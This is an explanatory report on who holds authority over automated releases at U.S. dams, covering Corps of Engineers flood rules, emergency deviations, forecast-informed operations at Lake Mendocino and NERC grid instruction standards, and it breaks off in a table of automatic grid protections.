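# Human and Regulatory Authority over Automated Control of Dams and Other Critical Infrastructure

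## What does it mean to have authority over a dam?

Authority over automated infrastructure is the right to decide what a dam, a power grid or a storm surge barrier does when a computer can run it. Law, contracts and working procedures together determine who has that right. Computers already open spillway gates and balance electricity supply against demand, and engineers are now testing artificial intelligence (AI) for the higher-level decisions that direct these operations. At a dam, the central decision is how much water to release, and when. Releasing too much floods people downstream, while releasing too little fills the empty space behind the dam. If a big flood then arrives, the water can rise until it threatens the dam itself.

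Authority over a dam usually involves three roles. The owner is the organisation legally responsible for the dam and its safety. The operator is the person on duty who runs the equipment. The regulator is the public body that sets or approves the operating rules and can enforce them. In the United States, those rules are in a water control manual, the approved document on how a reservoir must be run, including its release rules. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers owns more than 700 dams, according to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, and its district offices work from such manuals. The Corps also writes the flood rules for dams that others own but that federal money helped pay for. One is Seven Oaks Dam, a 550-foot embankment on the Santa Ana River in southern California, which the Corps finished in 2000 and handed over to three counties.

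### The water behind the dam

Engineers divide a reservoir into zones by height, and the rules change as the water rises from one zone to the next. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Pipestem Reservoir Allocations* (2019) gives the figures for a reservoir in North Dakota, with volumes in acre-feet. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.

| Zone, from the bottom up | Top of the zone (feet above sea level) | Volume (acre-feet) |
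|---|---|---|
| Conservation storage (at Pipestem, the "multipurpose pool") | 1,442.5 | 8,354 |
| Flood control space | 1,496.3 | 135,040 |
| Surcharge | 1,502.8 | 34,305 |

Conservation storage is the water people want to keep for supply, hydropower, fish or boating. Flood control space stays empty between floods to hold the next one. At Pipestem it is sixteen times the size of the pool beneath it. Surcharge is water above that space. It begins at the crest of the emergency spillway, an overflow channel, so above this level water leaves the reservoir whether or not anyone opens a gate. The top of the dam is only 4.7 feet above the top of the surcharge, and water running over an earth dam can wash it away.

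At many reservoirs, the boundary between conservation storage and flood control space moves with the seasons, following a line called the rule curve. *Adapting to Change*, from Stanford's Water in the West, describes a common curve that is low in the wet months and rises as the rain eases and demand for water grows. Folsom Lake, above Sacramento, holds 967,000 acre-feet when full, of which up to 600,000 is flood control space, according to *Forecast-Based Operations at Folsom Dam and Lake* (Forbis, 2019). When the full 600,000 applies, 367,000 acre-feet remain for everything else. The curve limits ordinary storage, but during a flood the water may rise above it into the space reserved for floodwater, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes for its Oregon reservoirs.

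Decisions are hardest in the surcharge. Tustison (2025), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, describes a scheme for Folsom in which managers would temporarily let water rise into the surcharge, if the forecast is favourable, to avoid releasing more than 160,000 cubic feet per second. Higher flows cause damage downstream. Holding the water back protects people downstream but reduces the dam's safety margin. Tustison classes this as a temporary deviation, a permitted departure from the approved rules.

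### From rain gauge to open gate

A release at Seven Oaks starts with measurement. Gauges in the catchment transmit rainfall and water levels by radio once or twice a day in quiet weather. When a reading passes a set threshold, they transmit automatically and much more often, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers.

Forecasters then have to use the rain to predict inflow, the water about to enter the reservoir. Computer models do much of this work. For one southeastern reservoir, the National Weather Service (2026) publishes automated model output every three hours. In one run from May, the simulated inflow rises from about 3,000 to 7,300 cubic feet per second within twelve hours. The same page lists a telephone number for users who want to discuss the figures with the forecasters.

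Choosing the release comes down to a running balance:

new storage = old storage + inflow − release

The design flood for Seven Oaks brings 115,000 acre-feet in four days. A flow of one cubic foot per second amounts to about two acre-feet a day, so a release of 500 cubic feet per second would pass about 4,000 acre-feet over the four days. The remaining 111,000 would almost fill the dam's 113,600 acre-feet of flood control space. A release of 7,000 cubic feet per second, the most the plan permits, would pass about 55,500 acre-feet.

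Seven Oaks cannot always release water at the higher rate, because a second dam, Prado, stands downstream. While the water behind Prado is rising, Seven Oaks may release no more than 500 cubic feet per second, according to the Seven Oaks Dam Steering Committee's *Work Plan for Seven Oaks Dam Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* (2024). Orange County's staff choose the release rate. They follow Weather Service forecasts for about a week before a storm and adjust releases as it approaches to lower the reservoir in time.

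Dams differ in how much of this choice is calculation. The procedure in Whitin's *Folsom Joint Federal Project Forecast Operations Study* starts with the inflow volume that has a one-in-four chance of being exceeded over the next one, two, three and five days. If that volume exceeds 300,000 acre-feet, managers increase the release; otherwise, they leave it unchanged. A computer can run that test without help, but the size of the increase depends on "confidence and risk", and the procedure's flow chart has no formula for either.

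The next step is the command, which at Seven Oaks travels by radio or telephone from Orange County's Storm Operation Center to the operators at the dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Standing Instructions to the Project Operators (Dam Tender) for Water Control* (2003) requires at least two operators to be on hand. They set the gates and then report back. Two of the gates, each five feet by nine, control the main tunnel.

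At a dam with automated gates, the command goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives gates, pumps and valves. The PLC receives a target opening, starts the hoist motor, compares the gate's measured position with the target many times a second, and stops the motor when the two match. Engineers call PLCs and their sensors and networks operational technology. Anyone who can send the PLC a target opening can move the gate, with or without authorization, unless the software has its own limits.

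The last step is to warn people downstream before the water arrives. The operators notify local authorities of a coming release when the Storm Operation Center tells them to, or on their own initiative if communications are down. The National Weather Service issues flood warnings to the general public.

### Five powers in one word

Authority over this chain of steps consists of five powers: setting the rules, making decisions within them, departing from them, carrying out the action, and stopping it. At Seven Oaks, a different office holds each power.

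| Power | Holder at Seven Oaks Dam |
|---|---|
| To set the rules | The Corps's Los Angeles District, which writes the water control plan and the manual |
| To decide within them | Orange County's Storm Operation Center, which orders each release |
| To depart from them | The Corps's South Pacific Division, which approves deviations |
| To carry out the action | San Bernardino County's flood control district, whose operators move the gates |
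| To stop it | California's Division of Safety of Dams, part of a state department that can take over the dam |

The first four entries follow the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Control Management*, a chapter of the dam's manual, which dates from 2003 and was still in force in 2024. Orange County Public Works still lists its own flood staff as the people who regulate the reservoir. Two of the five holders belong to the same agency, and they are not fully separate because the division also approves the plan that the district writes. Their partial separation still means that the district cannot waive its own rules without asking a higher office.

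At Seven Oaks, the line between deciding and carrying out is much sharper. Operators work the controls but have almost no say over the water, because they may not change a gate setting without approval from the Storm Operation Center, even when the change would not affect the reservoir.

California's power to stop includes taking control of a dam in an emergency. Under section 6110 of the California Water Code, the state's water department must act immediately if a dam is so dangerous that there is no time for a formal order, or if a flood threatens it. The department may then lower or empty the reservoir (section 6111), and it remains in "full charge and control" until the danger has passed (section 6112). These powers cover the safety of the structure and give the state no general right to overrule decisions about ordinary water releases.

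Emergencies change who holds these powers. If the operators lose contact with the Storm Operation Center while the water is rising, they leave the gates at the last ordered setting. If the level has fallen for eight hours and they still have no contact, they follow a printed schedule. With the water between 2,273 and 2,298 feet, for example, they open each main gate 1.8 feet, for a release of about 2,000 cubic feet per second. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also lets them act independently when communications have failed or the situation demands immediate action, provided they report it as soon as they can. Operators who ordinarily may not move a gate without an order then hold three of the five powers: they decide, they depart from the rules if they must, and they move the gates.

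Automation can shift one of these powers without shifting the others. A PLC that moves a gate to an ordered position only carries out a decision. Software that decides how much water to release may look the same to someone watching the gate, but it is a much larger step.

### How much the computer does

Each power can pass to a computer in part. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, worked on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and their study is the origin of a widely used ten-level scale. At the bottom a person does everything. At the top the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. For a dam the scale reduces to four arrangements:

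- Advice: the computer proposes a release, and a person decides and acts.
- Action after approval: the computer prepares the command but cannot send it until a person agrees.
- Action under supervision: the computer sends the command itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Action alone: the computer sends the command and nobody is watching.

Engineers call the second arrangement "human in the loop" and the third "human on the loop". *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats the difference between these two as the crucial one, because approval is part of the decision and an override is not. If the person on duty falls asleep, the gate stays where it is with a human in the loop but moves with a human on the loop. Neither outcome is safe in itself, since a gate that stays shut in a rising flood can be the worse failure.

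Sharma and Pursiainen add another arrangement, "human in command", in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the machine must escalate a problem. Of the five powers, this is the power to set the rules. It can coexist with any of the four arrangements above, so an official's promise that people will remain in command does not guarantee that anyone will approve a particular release.

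The term "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human. If software at Seven Oaks proposed a water release and the operators at the dam had to approve it, a person would be in the loop, but the wrong one, because the decision belongs to Orange County.

A single level of automation for a whole dam is also too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding how far to automate each of a system's four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At Seven Oaks, gauges gather information automatically and models do part of the analysis, while people select the release and move the gates. Most arguments about automating dams concern the third function, selecting a decision.

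### Fixed rules, learned rules and agents

The level of automation doesn't specify what kind of machine is doing the work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. This definition covers three quite different things.

Fixed automation follows a rule that an engineer wrote. The printed schedule at Seven Oaks is such a rule. People carry it out, but a PLC could follow the same table. The same water level always produces the same gate opening, and a regulator can read every line of the table before approving it. Engineers can add interlocks, which are conditions that block an action, and an operating envelope, which sets the limits within which the system may act without human approval.

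A learned controller is trained on records of past operation or on simulated floods. The resulting rule is a large set of numbers that converts inputs such as water level and forecast inflow into an amount of water to release. It may handle combinations of conditions that no one writing a release table anticipated. Engineers can't check the rule by reading it, so they have to test it on many cases, and again whenever they retrain it.

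The cases that matter most have the least data. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that reliance on historical data can limit how well an AI system copes with novel situations. For example, when the remains of Hurricane Helene reached Tennessee in September 2024, the flood at Nolichucky Dam was beyond a one-in-13,000-year event, according to Anderson and Britt (2025), in *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*. No gauge record contains anything like it. Simulated floods can fill part of the gap, but the controller is then only as good as the simulation.

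Fixed rules have a version of the same weakness. The operating guides at TVA's *River Forecast Center*, which schedules releases across a 49-dam river system, are based on a little over a century of rain and runoff data. A written rule may be wrong in an unprecedented flood, but it has a narrower advantage, because people can find out beforehand exactly what it will do.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps with software tools. A learned controller turns readings into a gate setting, but an agent given a general instruction to prepare for a storm might look up the forecast, run an inflow model, search the water control manual, draft a release order and message the operator, in an order nobody fixed in advance. A device doesn't need this capability to act alone, since a simple float valve does so every day without software.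 The agent's effect on the river depends on the tools and permissions people give it. It could move a gate if it had access to the PLC, but if it is allowed only to read data and write messages, it can do no more than advise, however capable it is.

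## Who may decide a dam's releases, and who may depart from the rules?

At many American dams, authority over releases depends on the water level. The owner decides how to use ordinary stored water. Once water enters the flood control space, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sets the rules. If that space fills and the water keeps rising, responsibility returns to the owner, because the dam may be in danger.

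The Corps's power comes from section 7 of the Flood Control Act of 1944, which told the Army to write rules for flood control and navigation storage in any reservoir built partly or wholly with federal money for those purposes. The Tennessee Valley Authority is exempt except when floods threaten the lower Ohio and Mississippi rivers, when it must follow the Army's instructions on how much water to send into the Ohio.

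The Corps carries out this duty through a 1978 regulation, section 208.11 of title 33 of the Code of Federal Regulations (33 CFR 208.11). The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists the dams the regulation covers, including Hoover, Grand Coulee, Shasta, Folsom and Oroville. Some belong to power companies, whose federal licences can require them to follow Army rules during floods. According to paragraph (a) in FindLaw's copy, the regulation excludes dams that the Corps both owns and operates, where the Corps is also the regulator.

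For each dam on the list, the Corps writes a water control plan, the part of the manual that governs flood releases. It also prepares a diagram or table of releases, which the Corps and the owner both sign. If the Corps and the owner can't agree on a plan, the Corps's version is official until they settle their differences.

### Who decides at each water level

Oroville Dam in northern California belongs to the state. Its reservoir has up to 750,000 acre-feet of flood control space, between 848.5 and 900 feet above sea level. When the water is below that space, the flood regulation lets the state decide how much to send to farms, cities and turbines, within the limits set by permits and other laws. When the water rises into the space, the Corps's plan applies. On January 9, 2026, the state released water to stay within the flood storage limit, according to a press release in *Updated State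 Water Project and Central Valley Project permits deliver water supply* (Maven's Notebook, 2026). More than 250,000 acre-feet flowed out under the Golden Gate Bridge that day, but no permit allowed the state to move the water it had released to storage farther south.

Managers must empty the flood control space as fast as they safely can, to be ready for the next storm, but they must not push the river downstream above its controlling level. Each day, the owner normally calculates the inflow, the flood space in use and the release that the plan requires, and reports the results to the Corps. The Corps can take over these daily decisions whether or not the owner asks, either as a continuing arrangement or temporarily in an emergency.

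In the surcharge, the eCFR text makes the owner, rather than the Corps, responsible for both the dam's safety and regulating the water. The Corps may offer advice, preferably at the owner's request. The owner may use or ignore that advice, and remains fully responsible even after taking it.

The reversal makes sense because holding water back can now endanger the dam. But the handover also gives the final say to the body whose first duty is to the dam, just when people downstream have the most to lose from a large release.

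Older rules for individual dams show the change more sharply. At Twin Buttes Dam in Texas, the Corps's district engineer directed releases when the water was between 1,940.2 and 1,969.1 feet, and limited the Concho River's flow near San Angelo to 25,000 cubic feet per second. Above 1,969.1 feet, the dam had to release water at "the maximum rate possible". Its outlets can pass about 32,470 cubic feet per second at that level, so the rule then required a release well above the river's limit.

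The Twin Buttes rule dates from 1966. The 1978 regulation replaced the older published rules for the dams on its list, which include Twin Buttes and the two Oklahoma dams below, Altus and Pensacola. The text of the older rules is still in the code, and it describes such arrangements in more detail than the general regulation does.

### Departing from the plan

An owner normally needs advance approval to deviate from the approved plan, either from the Chief of Engineers, who commands the Corps, or from someone the Chief has authorised. For a long deviation, the owner and the Corps must first study the proposal together and conclude that it won't undermine the plan as a whole.

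An emergency reverses the order. The owner may act without permission if an immediate, short-term departure is necessary to protect the dam or avoid another serious hazard. The steps are then:

1. The owner changes the release.
2. It reports the change to the Corps immediately, by the fastest means available.
3. It confirms the change in writing the same day and gives its reasons.
4. It obtains the Corps's express approval if it wants to continue.

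The regulation doesn't define "short-term" in hours, and it makes no exception for a release that software has chosen. If an automatic controller opened a gate to protect the dam, the owner would still have to explain the decision in writing by the end of the day, which would be hard if nobody could work out why the controller had acted.

In an emergency, the Corps may itself temporarily change the plan, using the fastest means of communication, and must send the owner written reasons the same day. Under the Corps's internal policy, in eCFR's *Water control management (ER 1110-2-240)*, the Chief of Engineers may also "authorize or direct" a deviation. The Corps could therefore order an owner to depart from the plan it signed.

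The owner's say in such a change once varied from dam to dam. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, owns both Twin Buttes and Altus. At Twin Buttes, the Corps's district engineer could change the flood rules during a flood and only had to inform the Bureau, but at Altus the Bureau had to approve the change. The Bureau could also take over operation of Altus whenever it judged that following the rules would endanger the dam, provided it told the district engineer.

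The Bureau of Reclamation similarly told staff, in instructions archived in 2008, to follow its standing procedures strictly and to clear any deviation in advance, except in an emergency.

If an owner refuses to comply, a local Corps commander raises the matter with whoever runs the dam, then puts it in writing. The Chief of Engineers can send a letter explaining the rules and notifying the owner that it is violating federal regulations. If the refusal continues, the commander asks the Corps's lawyers to act. None of these steps gives the Corps physical control of the gates, and a flood could end before the second letter arrives, so compliance during a flood depends on the owner and its operators.

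| Water level or situation | Who decides the release | How the rules allow a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation storage | The owner, or another agency with authority over the supply | The flood plan doesn't control ordinary releases. At Altus, lowering the water before a flood required the owner's agreement. |
| Flood control space | The owner, following the Corps's plan, unless the Corps takes over daily decisions | The Corps approves a deviation in advance. In an emergency, the owner may act first and report at once, or the Corps may change the plan. |
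| Surcharge | The owner, with the Corps's advice if it wants it | The owner may act at once to protect the dam. It needs approval to continue a deviation from the plan. |
| Communications lost in an emergency | The operator at the dam, under standing instructions | The instructions apply until contact returns. |

### When communications fail

All these procedures depend on people being able to reach each other. The regulation therefore requires each manual to include instructions to the "dam tender", the operator at the dam, for emergencies when communications fail. The Corps writes these instructions in advance. At Seven Oaks, operators first leave the gates alone and later follow a printed schedule.

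The 1968 rule for Altus went further, because it could require larger releases when operators lost contact with both supervising offices. The reservoir's flood control space lies between elevations of 1,559 and 1,562 feet. When communications worked, operators released either the inflow or 2,000 cubic feet per second, whichever was smaller. They released more only if a forecast showed the water rising above 1,562 feet. If they could reach neither the Bureau's regional office nor the Corps's district office, they had to match the release to the inflow until all the gates were fully open. They then kept releasing at that rate until the water fell back to 1,559 feet.

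Suppose 10,000 cubic feet per second is flowing into Altus. Under the normal rule, the dam releases 2,000 and stores 8,000, which would fill its 21,448 acre-feet of flood control space in about 32 hours. With communications down, the dam releases all 10,000 and the reservoir stops rising. People downstream get five times as much water, but the isolated operator doesn't have to guess how long the storm will last, and the flood control space doesn't fill while the operator waits for an order that may not arrive.

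Pensacola Dam had a third arrangement, dating from 1945. The district engineer supplied detailed emergency instructions, which took effect only when nobody could reach the district by telephone, telegraph or any other means. The operator had no general permission to improvise. Such standing instructions are the part of a manual most like a computer program, because they have to work without anyone to interpret them.

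In Japan, a similar change of method is a planned stage of flood operation. In an ordinary flood, a Japanese flood control dam releases less water than it receives and stores the rest. If the flood is about to exceed the dam's storage capacity, its managers switch to an exceptional operation and raise the release in stages until it equals the inflow. This used to be called "proviso operation", after the exception clause in the operating rules. Managers at the Nomura and Kanogawa dams in Ehime Prefecture made the switch in July 2018, and people died in the flooding downstream.

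A dam in this mode no longer reduces the flood, but it doesn't add to the peak inflow either. The Japanese approach differs from the American emergency deviation mainly in when the release is justified. The American owner departs from the plan and explains why the same day, while Japan's rules already include the exception, so people can debate before the flood whether such a release is acceptable. The old Altus and Twin Buttes rules were closer to the Japanese approach because they also fixed in advance what to do when storage ran out. Under either approach, the courts decide who pays for the damage.

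### How forecasts gained a formal role at Lake Mendocino

Some American flood rules used forecasts long before the current programmes. The Altus rule, for example, allowed early releases when the predicted runoff would more than fill the conservation storage. Using a forecast to keep water in the flood control space carries a different risk, because a mistake then leaves less room for the flood. The Corps has taken this practice furthest at Lake Mendocino in northern California.

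The Corps owns the lake's Coyote Valley Dam, so the dam is not on the 208.11 list, but authority over releases still changes with the water level. The Corps decides releases when the lake is above its water supply pool. When the lake is within that pool, Sonoma Water, the county water agency, decides them, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). CEQAnet's *Petitions Requesting Approval of Temporary Urgency Changes in Water Right Permits* explains that Sonoma Water does so under a 1986 state water board decision that sets minimum flows in the Russian River.

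For decades, the rule curve limited winter storage to 68,400 acre-feet. After a storm, the Corps had to release any water above that limit to make room for another storm, even if none was coming.

This became a bigger problem after 2006, when a hydropower project began sending less water into the basin from the neighbouring Eel River. The average transfer fell from about 150,000 acre-feet a year to about 65,000, according to the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request, Lake Mendocino* (2019). FIRO, or forecast-informed reservoir operations, means using weather and river forecasts to decide whether to keep or release water. In five of the years from 2007 to 2015, Sonoma Water had to ask the state for permission to leave less water in the river, to avoid draining the lake.

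Corps policy was cautious about forecasts. Under a sentence added in May 2016, managers could use them for planning, but releases should follow the plan based on "observed conditions within the watershed to the extent practicable". This meant managers should normally act on rain that had already fallen. In *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations: National Screening Update*, Talbot and Yeates (2026) of the Corps emphasise the phrase "to the extent practicable". They read the change as permission to use forecasts in water operations, but note that it didn't explain how.

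The steering committee, which included the Corps, Sonoma Water and Scripps, used the deviation procedure to find out. For water year 2019, which began in October 2018, the Corps approved a planned deviation that let it store up to 11,650 acre-feet above the rule curve from November through February. That raised the winter limit to 80,050 acre-feet. From March, the limit rose by 436 acre-feet a day until it reached the summer level of 111,000 acre-feet in May.

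A computer model recommended releases based on current storage, downstream conditions and an ensemble forecast, which is a set of possible river flows. The request said the new information would "inform (but not control)" operations and that Corps staff would keep "full operational control and authority", which matches the "advice" arrangement described earlier.

For the following year, the committee asked for one addition. The Corps would be able to release water from the supply pool before a storm, but only if the forecast tools recommended it and Sonoma Water, which would lose the water if the storm missed, approved it in coordination with the federal fisheries agency. The computer recommendation alone could not authorise a release.

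The committee first tested the model without letting it affect the dam. In a daily simulation from December 2016 to June 2017, the simulated lake had lower peak storage than the real one during the main part of the flood season and ended May with about 5,000 acre-feet more water. The simulation covered one very wet season, so it showed little about how the method would perform in a drought.

In water year 2019, Corps staff stored water from the first big storm in the flood control space, then released some of it when forecasts showed more storms coming. The lake stayed well below the emergency spillway. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee compared the results with a simulation of the old rules and found no increase at the town of Hopland in flows above 8,000 cubic feet per second, the level at which nuisance flooding begins there. It also found that the extra storage had not been necessary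 that year, because there was plenty of rain. The committee had requested the trial it was evaluating and wanted another, although the flows and lake levels were measurements.

The next year, the third driest in a 127-year record, was a harder test of water supply. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that the method increased storage by 19 percent, or more than 11,000 acre-feet.

The Corps approved a new water control manual on October 8, 2025. The manual allows the same 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage at the Corps's discretion and leaves the legal boundary between the flood and supply pools unchanged. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft environmental assessment, reservoir operators "retain full operational control and authority".

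Before the trials, managers needed approval to deviate from the rules if they wanted to keep water above the rule curve. Now the rules allow this as an ordinary decision. The change saves yearly requests, but it also removes one occasion for a higher office to review the evidence before agreeing.

Talbot and Yeates describe the manual as the first to formally include this flexibility. Managers at Lake Mendocino use forecasts to save water, and LAist has reported on a similar strategy at Folsom.

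Section 1162 of the Water Resources Development Act of 2024 requires the Army to include forecast-informed operations, "to the maximum extent practicable", when it updates a manual for one of the Corps's own reservoirs or a reservoir under section 7. Under the new law, the Corps needs a practical reason to leave forecasts out, whereas the 2016 policy made observed conditions the default and forecasts the exception.

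### How much water does it save?

According to Scripps, the method saved nearly 30,000 acre-feet in Lake Mendocino over the three years before the manual was signed. Talbot and Yeates report that the extra water in Lake Mendocino and nearby Lake Sonoma together would have supplied 22,000 homes in 2020, 48,000 in 2023 and 58,000 in 2026. They list no gain for 2021 or 2022.

They value the 2026 gain at about $29 million. Each year's dollar figure works out to about $500 per home, so the dollar figures are converted from the water figures and aren't separate evidence of benefit. Including Prado Dam in southern California, the total is $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research and development. Prado's gain fell from 12,200 homes in 2024 to 1,300 in 2026, which suggests that a large gain in one year is a poor predictor of later gains.

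Tom Corringham and Denali Pinto of Scripps led a study that estimated the possible saving across California at $100 million to $200 million a year, as Environmental News Network's *Study* reported in September 2026. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Study* (2026) gives the volume of water as 100 billion to 160 billion gallons a year (roughly 307,000 to 491,000 acre-feet), or about 3 to 5 percent of the nine million acre-feet of additional supply that California wants by 2040. An independent estimate would be useful because Scripps helps to run the programme.

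The method can also help with flood control. An assessment with the Scripps Institution of Oceanography used past forecasts to test whether earlier releases at Oroville and New Bullards Bar, both on the 208.11 list, could make more room for storm water. The method, combined with a planned second spillway at New Bullards Bar, could lower peak flows downstream during long storms.

### What if the forecast is wrong?

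Managers lose supply if they release water for a forecast storm that never arrives. If they instead keep water because the forecast is dry and a storm comes, they have less space for the flood. The second error is more dangerous, and the limit at Lake Mendocino restricts how much damage it can do.

The lake can hold 116,500 acre-feet before water reaches the spillway. With storage at the old winter line of 68,400, that leaves 48,100 for a flood. If managers have used the whole 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage, 36,450 remain, about 24 percent less. In the worst forecast error, only this smaller space would be available for the flood, unless managers had time to release the extra water before the storm.

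The forecast has to be reliable three to five days ahead. Talbot and Yeates allow two days to release the extra water, at an average of about 2,900 cubic feet per second, and the water then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. Water released too late could reach Guerneville together with the storm and make the flood worse.

The Corps's notice describes decisions based on a five-day "deterministic" forecast, meaning a single predicted series of flows. The model in the trials used an ensemble, which is a set of possible series. A single forecast is easier to put into a rule, but it doesn't show how likely a much wetter outcome is. Managers can also look at other forecasts, and they have the discretion to release the extra water if they don't trust the prediction. A fixed rule would make their decisions more predictable but would remove that protection.

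Much of California's heavy rain comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that arrive from the Pacific. Meteorologists can often forecast them, which gives California an advantage that many other places lack. In water year 2026, aircraft made 68 flights over the ocean to collect data for these forecasts and dropped 1,566 instruments into the storms.

Talbot and Yeates compare how well forecasts predicted the heaviest 5 percent of precipitation across the United States between 2000 and 2019. Skill was highest in the West and lower in the central states and the Southeast, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the rain. The remains of a hurricane caused the 2024 flood at Nolichucky Dam in Tennessee. The comparison covers only forecasts one to three days ahead, a shorter period than Lake Mendocino needs.

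Good results on the Russian River are therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work at a dam in Tennessee or Oklahoma. The Corps screens for places with good forecasts, short lead times, and a real conflict over water that more flexibility could solve. Those conditions help define "maximum extent practicable." A manager in the Southeast could reasonably conclude that it isn't yet practicable to keep water in the flood control space based on a forecast.

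### Does the manual describe what people do?

For years, Lake Mendocino's manual set the winter storage limit at 68,400 acre-feet, while approved deviations legally allowed 80,050. Someone who read only the manual would have misunderstood how the Corps was running the lake. The manual's flood schedules had not changed since the dam opened in 1959.

The Corps's manuals use rainfall and water records from the decades before each dam was built, according to Stanford's Water in the West. Corps policy requires plans to be kept up to date, but GAO's *Additional Steps Needed for Review and Revision of Water Control Manuals* (2016) reports that only one of the Corps's eight divisions tracked whether the plans reflected actual operations. Officials said they reviewed manuals informally, but without records, nobody could tell how many reviews had taken place or what they had found.

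The federal code has similar problems. The eCFR gives two sizes for the flood control space between the same two elevations at Altus. The 1968 rule, based on a 1953 survey, gives 21,448 acre-feet, while the general list gives 19,600. Sediment, which gradually fills reservoirs, may explain the difference. For Folsom, the list gives 400,000 acre-feet of flood control space, although the current rules can require up to 600,000. An engineer who programmed a controller with the code's Folsom figure could leave 200,000 acre-feet too little room for a flood.

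The Corps avoided this problem when it rewrote the published rule for Marshall Ford Dam in Texas in 2014. The new rule requires the owner to follow the most recently approved plan and lists the offices to contact about it, but contains no elevations or release rates. The legal text can no longer contradict the plan, but readers have to obtain the plan to learn what the rule requires.

Even an up-to-date manual may leave out much of what experienced staff do. Boise State University's *Coupled Human and Natural Systems Projects* describes an attempt to model reservoir operations in the Upper Boise Basin in Idaho from the water control manual. The researchers hypothesize that the manual isn't detailed enough to reproduce actual operations, because institutional habits and standards also affect when people store or release water. This is plausible because written rules often leave room for judgement,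 as the Folsom procedure does on the size of a release.

The Corps has a practical reason to close such gaps. Its policy in the eCFR is that owners should, as far as practicable, be able to follow the flood rules without asking the Corps to interpret them during operations. That clarity matters even more when a computer applies the rules. Software written from the manual would leave out any unwritten practice that keeps people safe. A controller trained on release records might pick up that practice, but it would also learn practices that no regulator had approved, and the records alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

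## Who is in command on the power grid and in a nuclear plant?

Power grids and nuclear plants rely less on unwritten practice than most dams do. Their rules define what counts as an order, who must obey it and who may operate the controls, so it is easier to tell what a computer may do in a person's place.

The reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. Under these standards, a reliability coordinator oversees a wide region. Within it, balancing authorities match electricity generation to demand, and transmission companies run the high-voltage lines. NERC uses "Transmission Operator" for the transmission company and "System Operator" for the person at the desk. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as ERCOT does in Texas.

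### Giving and refusing an order

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires transmission companies and balancing authorities to keep their own areas reliable, either by acting themselves or by issuing orders, which NERC calls Operating Instructions. Power plants and local distribution companies must comply with instructions from both.

The two bodies must also comply with each other's instructions, so a disagreement could produce a deadlock. The reliability coordinator can break it, because a separate NERC standard, IRO-001-4, requires all of them to follow the coordinator's instructions.

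A company may refuse an instruction only if it can't physically carry it out, or if doing so would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. Suppose a balancing authority orders a hydropower dam to run its turbines at full output. The company running the plant could refuse if its licence forbade such a large release into the river, but not because it wanted to save the water for a day with higher prices.

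The company must then tell whoever issued the instruction that it can't comply and, if auditors ask, produce a copy of the requirement it relied on. A refusal therefore has to rest on an existing rule or limit, and a belief that the order is unwise isn't enough. If a learned controller rejected an order because something similar had gone badly in its training data, the company would be in violation unless engineers could trace the rejection to one of the listed grounds.

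### Can software issue an Operating Instruction?

Under NERC's definition, an Operating Instruction is an order from the "operating personnel" who run the grid in real time, telling someone to alter some part of the system or keep it as it is (Federal Register, 2015). Discussing options doesn't count as a command.

On a plain reading, software can't issue such an instruction on its own authority. TOP-001 would not require anyone to follow a signal that a program chose and sent by itself, although a power plant's market contract could still require the plant to do so.

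The wording still allows software a large role. A transmission company can keep its area reliable through "its own actions", and TOP-001 doesn't specify that a person must take them. Software could open the company's own circuit breakers without instructing anyone. It can also shape the instructions people give. If an operator reads out a program's recommendation word for word, it becomes a valid Operating Instruction, and the power plant must obey it as if the operator had worked it out alone.

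Another standard, PER-003, requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission companies to staff their real-time positions with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which requires passing an exam. An uncertified trainee may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who remains responsible for it. A company could treat an AI assistant in much the same way, but it couldn't leave the assistant in charge of the position.

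TOP-001 also requires these operators' employers to give them the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. For example, an IT department can't take the monitoring system down for an update during a storm if the operator on duty objects. This authority would presumably also cover replacing an AI model in that system.

### Decisions too fast for people

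Some grid decisions leave no time for an instruction. The North American grid runs at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. When a large power plant fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Before any other response begins, the approximate rate is:

fall in hertz per second = 60 × share of power lost ÷ (2 × H)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. If H is 5 seconds and the grid suddenly loses 10 percent of its power, the frequency falls by 0.6 hertz per second. At that rate, it would reach 59.3 hertz, where some grids begin disconnecting customers, in about 1.2 seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to notice the alarm.

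Engineers therefore leave the first response to machines. The times below are typical values, and they vary with the equipment and the region.

| Automatic action | Trigger | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| A protective relay opens circuit breakers to isolate a line | A short circuit | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
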